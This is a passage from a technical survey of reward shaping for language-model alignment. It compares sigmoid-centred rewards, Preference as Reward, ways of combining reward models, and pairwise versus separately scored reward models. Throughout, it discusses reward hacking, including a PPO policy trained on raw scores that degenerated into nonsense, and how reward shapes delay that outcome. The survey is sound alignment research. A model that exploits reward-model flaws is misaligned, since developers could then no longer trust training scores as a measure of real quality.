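*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best threshold instead. It assumes that the reward lies between 0 and a maximum B, and finds the reward function that leads to the policy with the highest average quality. This function gives B to every response whose quality is above a threshold m(x) and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average quality of the resulting policy, because making a response more likely raises that average only if the response is better than the average.

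If the quality of the reference policy's responses follows a bell curve and B/β is 3, the threshold is the 88th percentile, close to the default that Wang and colleagues found by experiment. If B/β is 5, it rises to the 97th. But this calculation assumes that the reward model's scores match true quality. With an imperfect reward model, a threshold that high would favour the responses whose scores are most likely to be too high.

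A hard threshold also makes the reward jump when a score changes slightly, so Wang, Lin and colleagues replace it with a sigmoid centred on m(x). They tested this only for steering a fixed language model as it writes. In one setting, the m(x) version had an average score of 3.40, compared with 3.30 for a sigmoid centred on the average score and 3.26 for the untransformed reward. The same reward model steered the responses and scored them, so these scores are weak evidence of better answers. GPT-4 rated responses from the m(x) version better than or tied with those from the untransformed reward in 67% of comparisons.

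### Combining several reward models

Developers often want responses that are good in more than one way, such as helpful and harmless. The simplest approach is to add the scores from two reward models, but then a very high score for one property can make up for a poor score on the other. Wang and colleagues give this example:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of beating the reference on property A | 0.90 | 0.45 |
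| Chance of beating the reference on property B | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of score differences | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Chance of beating both references | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Adding the score differences treats the responses as equal. Adding the log-sigmoid-centred rewards instead gives

log P(good on A) + log P(good on B) = log [P(good on A) × P(good on B)]

If the two judgements are independent for a given response, the product is the chance that the response is good on both properties. The sum therefore acts as a logical AND, and with β = 1 it multiplies the probability of Response 1 relative to Response 2 by about 1.8. In practice the judgements may not be independent, since an annotator who dislikes a response's tone might mark it down on both properties.

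The references set the balance between the rewards, as weights do in a weighted sum. Lowering the reference for harmlessness makes that reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on helpfulness. In the experiments, the transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. It was already ahead when policies had barely moved from the SFT model and had little chance to exploit the reward model, so the AND effect probably accounts for some of the gain.

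*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, uses other approximations to a logical AND. One is the geometric mean of the rewards. It would rank responses exactly as the transformed sum does if it were applied to the probabilities of beating each reference, because its logarithm is the average of the log-probabilities that the transformed sum adds up. Another is a soft minimum, which makes training focus mostly on whichever property is worst.

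In GRPO, differences in scale between rewards cause another problem. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) adds a Bradley-Terry preference score for images to a checklist reward based on yes-or-no items, and finds that the reward with the larger variance dominates the sum. Adding rewards before normalising them also loses information. In a group of two responses with two yes-or-no rewards, a response that wins on both gets an advantage of +1, the same as one that wins on one and ties on the other. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, which makes these advantages +2 and +1.

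However, dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo the levelling-off. If every response in a group is far above the harmlessness reference, their transformed rewards are almost equal, but dividing by their small standard deviation makes the differences large again. Developers who want a property to stop mattering once it is good enough should leave out the division, as some variants of GRPO do.

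### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues use the implied preference probability itself as the reward. They call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). For M reference responses z₁ to z_M from the SFT model,

reward = average over m of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z_m))

The average of this reward over the policy's responses is its soft win rate against those references. Rewarding the quantile score instead would maximise the hard win rate. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) works out the best policy for that reward. Without ties, quantile scores are evenly spread under the reference policy, and the best policy multiplies the probability of a response with quantile score q by a factor proportional to exp(q/β). Its hard win rate is then

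1 / (1 − e^(−1/β)) − β

or 58% for β = 1 and 90% for β = 0.1, on every prompt and with any reward model.

Fu and colleagues use the sigmoid for two reasons. Its upper limit prevents very large rewards, which are hard for the critic to predict. The critic is a second model that PPO trains to predict future reward, and bad predictions from it destabilise the policy. The sigmoid is also steepest at zero, where the score differences start, so the policy learns quickly at first and more slowly as scores rise into the range where they are less reliable.

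The paper that introduced PAR also proves that PAR has the lowest variance of any reward with the same expected value, so using the probability as the reward is less noisy than drawing a random win or loss from it. The proof doesn't show that the sigmoid is better than a function with different expected values, such as the log-sigmoid.

For the main experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on the UltraFeedback data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the policies' answers against the SFT model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives win rates for five of the nine methods after one pass through the data, and the last column gives them at the best point during that pass. The length-controlled figures adjust for the judge's preference for longer answers.

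| Reward | Final win rate | Final, length-controlled | Best checkpoint, length-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.4% | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Averaged reward models (WARM) | 63.2% | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 (Minmax) | 70.9% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid-centred | 53.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 75.4% | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The final policy trained with raw scores wrote nonsense. When asked for slides about chips in aerospace, it wrote about "captivating cosmic threads". PAR had the highest final win rate. Fu and colleagues describe its lead as at least 5 percentage points, but their results show a lead of 4.4 points over Minmax, or 3.8 after controlling for length.

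The last column shows that PAR didn't produce a better policy than the other methods at their best. Its advantage is that performance stays high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. If they can test checkpoints often with a trustworthy judge, they could do about as well with raw scores.

Using one reference response per prompt worked about as well as using ten, but applying the sigmoid to raw scores with no reference worked much worse. This suggests that the reference helps mainly by removing the prompt offset, which one response can do roughly.

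PAR kept its win rate high during a second pass through the data, but WARM and Minmax didn't. Fu and colleagues still concede that reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model, is unavoidable if training goes on long enough. The sigmoid never becomes completely flat, and it preserves the reward model's ranking, so PAR also scores nonsense above a good answer if the reward model does.

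### Why the log-sigmoid results conflict

Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid-centred reward reduced reward hacking, while Fu and colleagues list it among the methods that failed to stop it. The two functions are almost the same above the reference:

| Score difference | Sigmoid | Slope of sigmoid | Log-sigmoid | Slope of log-sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0.98 |
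| −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid both have an upper limit, and their slopes shrink at nearly the same rate as they approach it. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a terrible response can get a reward of −10 or −20. Such rewards could disrupt the critic in the way Fu and colleagues describe. They also give the policy a clear training signal to avoid terrible responses, whereas the sigmoid gives bad and terrible responses almost the same reward.

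The position of the reference probably matters too. PAR compares the policy with ordinary SFT responses, but the log-sigmoid runs used the 85th percentile of their scores, about one standard deviation above the average. Suppose SFT scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the policy now scores 4 above their average. With an average SFT response as the reference, the sigmoid's slope is 0.02. The 85th percentile is about 2 below the policy's score, so the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.12, and the reward rises over six times as fast as the score increases.

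The experiments also tested different things. Wang and colleagues tried many KL penalties and compared policies that had moved equally far from the SFT model. Fu and colleagues used one weak penalty, β = 0.005, for every method. For the policy that maximises the penalised reward, β × KL can't exceed the gain in average reward. PAR's reward starts at about 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so this penalty allows a KL divergence of up to about 100, more than in the two runaway summarisation runs by Huang and colleagues. The penalty therefore offered little protection, and the methods had to rely on the shape of the reward and on stopping training in time.

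The results are compatible. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the log-sigmoid-centred reward produced the best single checkpoint, and its final policy was far better than the one trained on raw scores. It seems to delay and lessen reward hacking, but it needs a stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping than PAR does. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with raw scores, and might have helped with the log-sigmoid-centred reward too.

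When Fu and colleagues used GRPO, they saw no reward hacking even with raw scores, and PAR was only slightly better. They attribute this to GRPO's lack of a critic. If they are right, much of PAR's benefit is specific to PPO.

### When levelling off hides real gains

A reward that levels off shrinks the differences between high scores, whether they reflect real improvement or the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a policy's responses to a prompt score 4, 5, 6 and 7 above the reference, and the last really is much better than the others. The sigmoids of these differences are 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999. The variance of the rewards is about 28,000 times smaller than with raw scores, and the lower bound on training time that Razin and colleagues proved becomes about 30 times as large.

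*SHIFT* (2026) trains video generators with reward models that output a logit. Putting that logit through a sigmoid made the rewards so similar that training effectively stalled. Using raw logits and limiting the size of the advantages worked better. Simply capping the scores can also do harm. When Wang, Lin and colleagues capped all scores at a fixed value, one steering method's average score fell from 3.10 to 2.96, because the best answers got the same score as acceptable ones.

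In GRPO, if every response in a group gets the same high reward, all the advantages are zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) compared several remedies for this on reasoning tasks. Adding plausible wrong answers to the group worked best, and adjusting the reward statistics was less reliable.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. A reference that suits the SFT model may therefore be too low for the policy later in training. Developers can replace it with responses from a newer policy, but rewards from before and after the change then aren't comparable. They should also have people or an independent scorer check that the policy has improved, since the reward may be levelling off where the scores are no longer reliable.

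### Reward errors that help

Some reward errors do no harm in training, and a few speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy with one prompt, where each response has a weight that determines its probability. If the responses share no features, policy-gradient training changes each weight at the rate

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

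Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre response's weight grows at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, and the best response's at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, and the best response's weight grows slowly because the response is rare and its reward is only about 0.2 above the average.

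If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, only the best response is above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best response starts out rare enough. Other errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes, or a wrong score that stays below the policy's average. Giving a middling score to a bad but common response is harmful even if the best response still scores highest, because the policy can get stuck on the bad one.

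A reference score that is too low can cause the same problem. A response that scores 1.4 above the reference gets a PAR reward of 0.80, and one that scores 6 above gets 0.998, almost the same rewards as in the example. A higher reference score would keep the two rewards further apart.

Adding separate rewards can have a similar effect. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When the model already followed one instruction far more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both sometimes taught it both, but in other cases this failed and the half rewards worked.

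These findings also suggest a better way to choose a reward model. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as an error. Shang and colleagues ignore a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, since training wouldn't make that response more likely. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and treated another reward model's scores as the true quality. The adjusted accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would improve the policy most. But its correlation with the improvement was below 0.4, and in some settings negative, so the only reliable way to find out how well a reward model trains a policy is to train a policy with it and test that policy.

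## What changes when one model reads both answers together?

The reward models described so far score one response at a time, and researchers compare a response with the reference by subtracting their scores. A pairwise reward model reads the prompt, the candidate and the reference in a single input and predicts which response is better. It can compare the two texts directly, but it can't score a response without another one to compare it with.

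Most pairwise reward models for text are also generative, meaning they are language models that write their verdict as text, often after written reasoning. But the pairwise model in *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a system for generating driving scenes, writes no text, and some generative models read a single response and write a score for it. So when a generative pairwise model does better than an ordinary reward model, the cause may be the written reasoning rather than the side-by-side reading.

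### What each kind of model can express

A model that scores responses separately always puts them in one consistent order. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) traces this to the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that a preference depends only on the quality of each item, not on any interaction between the items.

A judge that reads two responses together can notice problems it would miss by reading them separately. If two summaries of a post give different dates for the same event, each may look fine alone, but the contradiction shows the judge what to check. *ReinDriveGen* tested the two approaches on pictures of vehicles, using the same frozen image encoder for both. The pairwise model predicted the preferred picture in 95% of test pairs, and the model that scored each picture separately did so in 91%. The comparison is clean but covers only one narrow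 visual task.

The evidence for text is harder to interpret. *RRC* started from one 3-billion-parameter language model and trained both a generative model that reads the two responses together and a scorer that scores each response separately. The generative model was much better at picking the preferred response on two benchmarks. But it was also trained on the annotators' written explanations, which the scorer was trained without, and it reasoned before answering.

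Pairwise models can also represent circular preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter, each 70% of the time. A model that scores each answer separately fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, which implies a probability of 0.5 for every pair. A pairwise model can give the correct probability of 0.7 for each preference.

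It isn't strictly necessary to read both responses together for this. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, in which swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the comparison. A simple function with this property gives each response two numbers, u and v, and computes

s(A, B) = u(A) × v(B) − v(A) × u(B)

If A is at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), then s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) all equal 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.70. If v is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to u(A) − u(B), an ordinary score difference.

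However, a circle in a model's verdicts may just be the result of mistakes. *Who can we trust?* calls such circles a pervasive problem with language-model judges, and only human choices on all three pairs can show whether people's preferences are circular too. The usual training algorithms also need one reward per response. In a perfect circle of three, each response wins once, so the rewards are equal again.

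### The gap between the two verdict tokens

A generative pairwise model typically answers "A" for the first response or "B" for the second. Just before it writes that token, it assigns a probability to each, and the pairwise counterpart of the score difference is

g(first, second) = log P("A") − log P("B")

If the model can only answer "A" or "B", the sigmoid of the gap g is the probability of "A", so g is a log-odds, like a score difference.

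In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the absolute value of this gap to decide when to reconsider a verdict. They found that the accuracy of Qwen3-14B rose steadily with the gap on general, coding and mathematical preference data. Their model, CAMEL, first gives a one-token verdict. If the gap is at least 5, that verdict is final. Otherwise, the model writes a short reconsideration and then a final verdict. The threshold is high, since a gap of 5 means odds of 148 to 1, or a probability of 0.993.

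| Version of CAMEL | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-token verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reconsiders if the gap is below 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always reconsiders | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

Reconsidering only the uncertain cases keeps about 70% of the gain from always reconsidering. The paper's headline figure of 82.9% comes from always reconsidering. The best earlier model, a separate scorer with 70 billion parameters, averaged 79.7%. CAMEL has only 14 billion parameters, but its one-token verdicts were about as accurate as the best separate scorers with 27 billion. Reading both responses together may have helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the written reconsideration.

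Rising accuracy doesn't make the gap calibrated. Training CAMEL made its gaps smaller overall, so a gap of 5 probably means something different before and after training. Anyone who wants to read the gap as a preference probability should fit a temperature to human choices, as they would for score differences.

The gap is also useful only before the model writes out its reasoning. *RRC* reports that the probabilities often collapse onto one verdict after that, presumably because the reasoning already includes it. To measure confidence after reasoning, researchers can run the comparison several times and count how often the model reaches each verdict.

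A model's reasoning is weak evidence that its verdict is sound. With only two possible verdicts, a model can be right by luck or for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with those of human annotators and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of one 7-billion-parameter reward model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged how well the critiques matched, including its own, and some critiques counted as flawed may make valid points that the annotators didn't.

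### Why the gap isn't a difference of two scores

Score differences add up along a chain of comparisons, and swapping the two responses changes only the sign. The verdict gap need not have either property, because the network computes it from the whole input, and the features it extracts from A can depend on whether B or C is next to it. For example, the gap could be 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C but only 0.3 for A over C, where score differences would add up to 2.

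Order matters because a language model reads from left to right, so it reads the second response in light of the first but not the other way round. It may also tend to answer "A" whatever the responses say. Suppose the gap favours the candidate by 2.0 when the candidate comes first, and the reference by 0.8 when the reference comes first. The implied probability that the candidate is better is 0.88 in the first order and 0.31 in the second.

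If coming first adds a fixed bonus p to a true lead s, then s + p = 2.0 and s − p = −0.8, so s is 0.6 and p is 1.4. In general,

s = [g(candidate, reference) − g(reference, candidate)] / 2

The bonus cancels, and the probability is σ(0.6), or 0.65. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.60, because the sigmoid is curved. Neither average removes a bias towards long answers, because that bias is the same in both orders, and neither makes the gaps additive.

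Some judges return only a verdict. *GenArena* (2026), which evaluates image generators, and *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This rule would record the example above as a tie and lose the lean towards the candidate.

*GenArena* treats verdicts that agree as high-confidence judgements, but a judge that tossed a coin would agree with itself half the time. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, measured agreement for three general-purpose models that judged pairs of edited images:

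| Judge | Same choice in both orders | Accuracy over both orders | Accuracy when the choices agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.3% | 51.4% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.9% | 62.0% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.6% | 65.8% | 71% |

The last column follows from the other two. When the two choices conflict, exactly one is right, so accuracy on those pairs is 50%, and the agreeing pairs must account for the rest. Qwen3.5-9B's two choices agreed less often than random guesses would, so position probably influenced it more than content did. Even its consistent choices were barely more accurate than guesses. These models weren't trained specifically as judges, so a trained pairwise model could be much more consistent.

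### How many comparisons are needed

With n responses to a prompt, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of calls needed to compare them all grows with the square of n. Comparing each response with k references takes n × k calls.

| Method | Calls | n = 8 | n = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate scores | n | 8 | 64 |
| One reference from the group, both orders | 2(n − 1) | 14 | 126 |
| Eight outside references, one order | 8n | 64 | 512 |
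| All pairs, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 |
| All pairs, both orders | n(n − 1) | 56 | 4,032 |

Comparing each of n responses with k references takes fewer calls than comparing every pair of responses only if k is less than (n − 1)/2. With eight responses and eight references, it takes 64 calls, while comparing every pair takes 28. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training a policy on the same hardware took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a judge that scored responses separately.

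### One response as the pivot

The pairwise method in the table that takes the least compute comes from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Meta. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the method picks one at random as the pivot. The judge reads the pivot with each of the others, in both orders, and scores both responses from 0 to 10 each time. Each response's reward is its average score over the comparisons it appears in, which is all 2(n − 1) for the pivot and two for each other response.

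They tested this on open-ended chat, with Qwen3-1.7B as both the policy and the judge and eight responses per prompt. Stronger models then measured the trained policies' win rates:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 37.5% | 39.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Separate scores | 40.1% | 46.2% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
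| Pivot | 41.0% | 42.8% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs | 43.9% | 49.2% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| All groups of three | 42.0% | 48.1% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

Comparing all pairs was better than separate scoring on every measure. Comparing each response only with the pivot gave mixed results. This did worse than separate scoring on the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate, and its leads on Arena-Hard were within the reported margins of error. One comparison per response may provide too little information, especially if the pivot is unusually good or bad.

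### Counting wins against fixed references

*RRC*, from August 2026, uses several references per prompt, which it calls anchors, and a fixed reference policy writes them. The judge compares each response o with each anchor a₁ to a_n, and the reward is

r(x, o) = α × (number of anchors that o beats)

With eight anchors and α = 0.1, as in the main experiments, the reward runs from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. Dividing it by 0.8 gives the share of anchors beaten. This share is a rough estimate of the response's chance of beating the reference policy, which makes it a pairwise version of the quantile score. GRPO cancels any constant factor, so α matters only when developers add another reward, such as the 1 that *RRC* adds for a correctly formatted answer when the policy reasons before responding.

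A second version needs no anchors and counts each response's wins against the others in its group. These comparisons can form a circle. To break it, *RRC* asks the judge about each pair several times and picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The order A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, and every other order contradicts at least 10, so the method ranks A first even though C narrowly beat A.

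The researchers trained LLaMA-3.1-8B with each type of reward, using reward models of the same size. These results are for policies that reason before answering:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Separate scores | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability against one reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
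| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Counting wins clearly did better than the other rewards. *RRC* credits this to using rankings instead of token probabilities, but the methods also use different references. The probability reward relies on a single reference written by the policy in training, while the anchor method uses eight fixed ones. More comparisons should make a reward less noisy, and *RRC* found that adding anchors improved results up to a point. A fairer test would average the verdict probabilities over the same eight anchors, reading them before any reasoning. The gains also didn't extend to general knowledge. On MMLU-Redux, the policy trained with anchors and no voting scored 55.4, the same as before reinforcement learning.

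The two ways of counting wins performed similarly, which makes sense because each response is compared with eight anchors or with the seven other responses in its group. They should differ more late in training. If the policy beats a typical anchor 99% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, a group of eight responses wins all 64 comparisons in 53% of cases. Every response then gets 0.8, so the group provides no learning signal for GRPO, much as when a sigmoid reward levels off. Counting wins within the group avoids this because some responses always lose. But unlike counting wins against fixed anchors, it can't show whether the whole group has improved.

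### The case for separate scores

Bai, Tang and colleagues considered pairwise judging for image generation but chose separate scores for training policies, for three reasons. A separate score can't change when two images swap places. Scoring a group takes one call per image. And an image's reward doesn't depend on which other image it was paired with.

The last point also applies to methods that derive separate scores from pairwise judgements. *RationalRewards* (2026) has a teacher model compare two images and then rate each one with that comparison as a hint. The paper acknowledges that the rating may still depend on the other image.

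The argument about order is the weakest of the three. Averaging over both orders removes much of the problem, and consistency doesn't make a scorer accurate, since it could consistently favour longer answers. The argument about compute is much stronger, particularly for large groups.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* adds that scoring each answer separately gives absolute scores, so developers can discard everything below a threshold. Using such a threshold is a mistake with a model trained only on comparisons within prompts, because of the prompt offset. It is more reasonable with the model in *Think Before You Score*, which was first trained on quality ratings on a fixed scale.

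That model, the Thinking Reward Model, is trained on comparisons but still scores each image separately. During training, it evaluates each of two images eight times, without seeing the other. An evaluation of the better image earns a reward if its score is above the worse image's average by a set margin, and an evaluation of the worse image earns one if its score is below the better image's average by that margin. This training raised accuracy on the image-editing pairs from 53.0% to 58.2%. Without this training, the same base model scored 51.4% when it saw both images together, while the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 65.8% that way. These results suggest that training and model size matter at least as much as whether the model sees one image or two.

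A drawback of written scores is that they often tie. Qwen3.5-9B gave both images the same score in 56.6% of pairs on one image-generation benchmark. Training cut this to 20.7%. Counting the remaining ties as half right lowered the trained model's accuracy from 67.9% to 63.9%. A reward model with a linear output layer hardly ever produces an exact tie.

### Which method suits which job

A pairwise model that reasons and judges both orders is usually worth the extra compute for comparing one candidate with one reference, because there are few calls to make and contradictions between the answers are easiest to spot side by side. Separate scores suit best-of-N selection with many samples, where comparing all pairs quickly takes too much compute. Developers could also shortlist a few responses with separate scores and compare only those directly.

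The results from Meta and *RRC* both support using pairwise rewards to train on open-ended tasks if developers have enough compute. For groups of about eight, the evidence better supports comparing all pairs. For much larger groups, using about eight fixed anchors takes far less compute, and developers should replace the anchors once the policy beats nearly all of them.

Comparing answers is less necessary when each one is either right or wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with judges that read one solution at a time. The model's average score on five competitions rose from 35.2% to 38.8% when the judge was an untrained copy of the same model that reasoned about each solution, and to 43.4% with a trained 32-billion-parameter judge. The best of three ordinary reward models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, raised it only to 36.1%.

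Using a pairwise judge doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies trained with a pairwise judge that didn't reason showed severe reward hacking, as did policies trained with judges that scored responses separately. Policies trained with a reasoning judge scored well when a stronger model evaluated them, but that model had also labelled the judges' training data, so it isn't an independent check.
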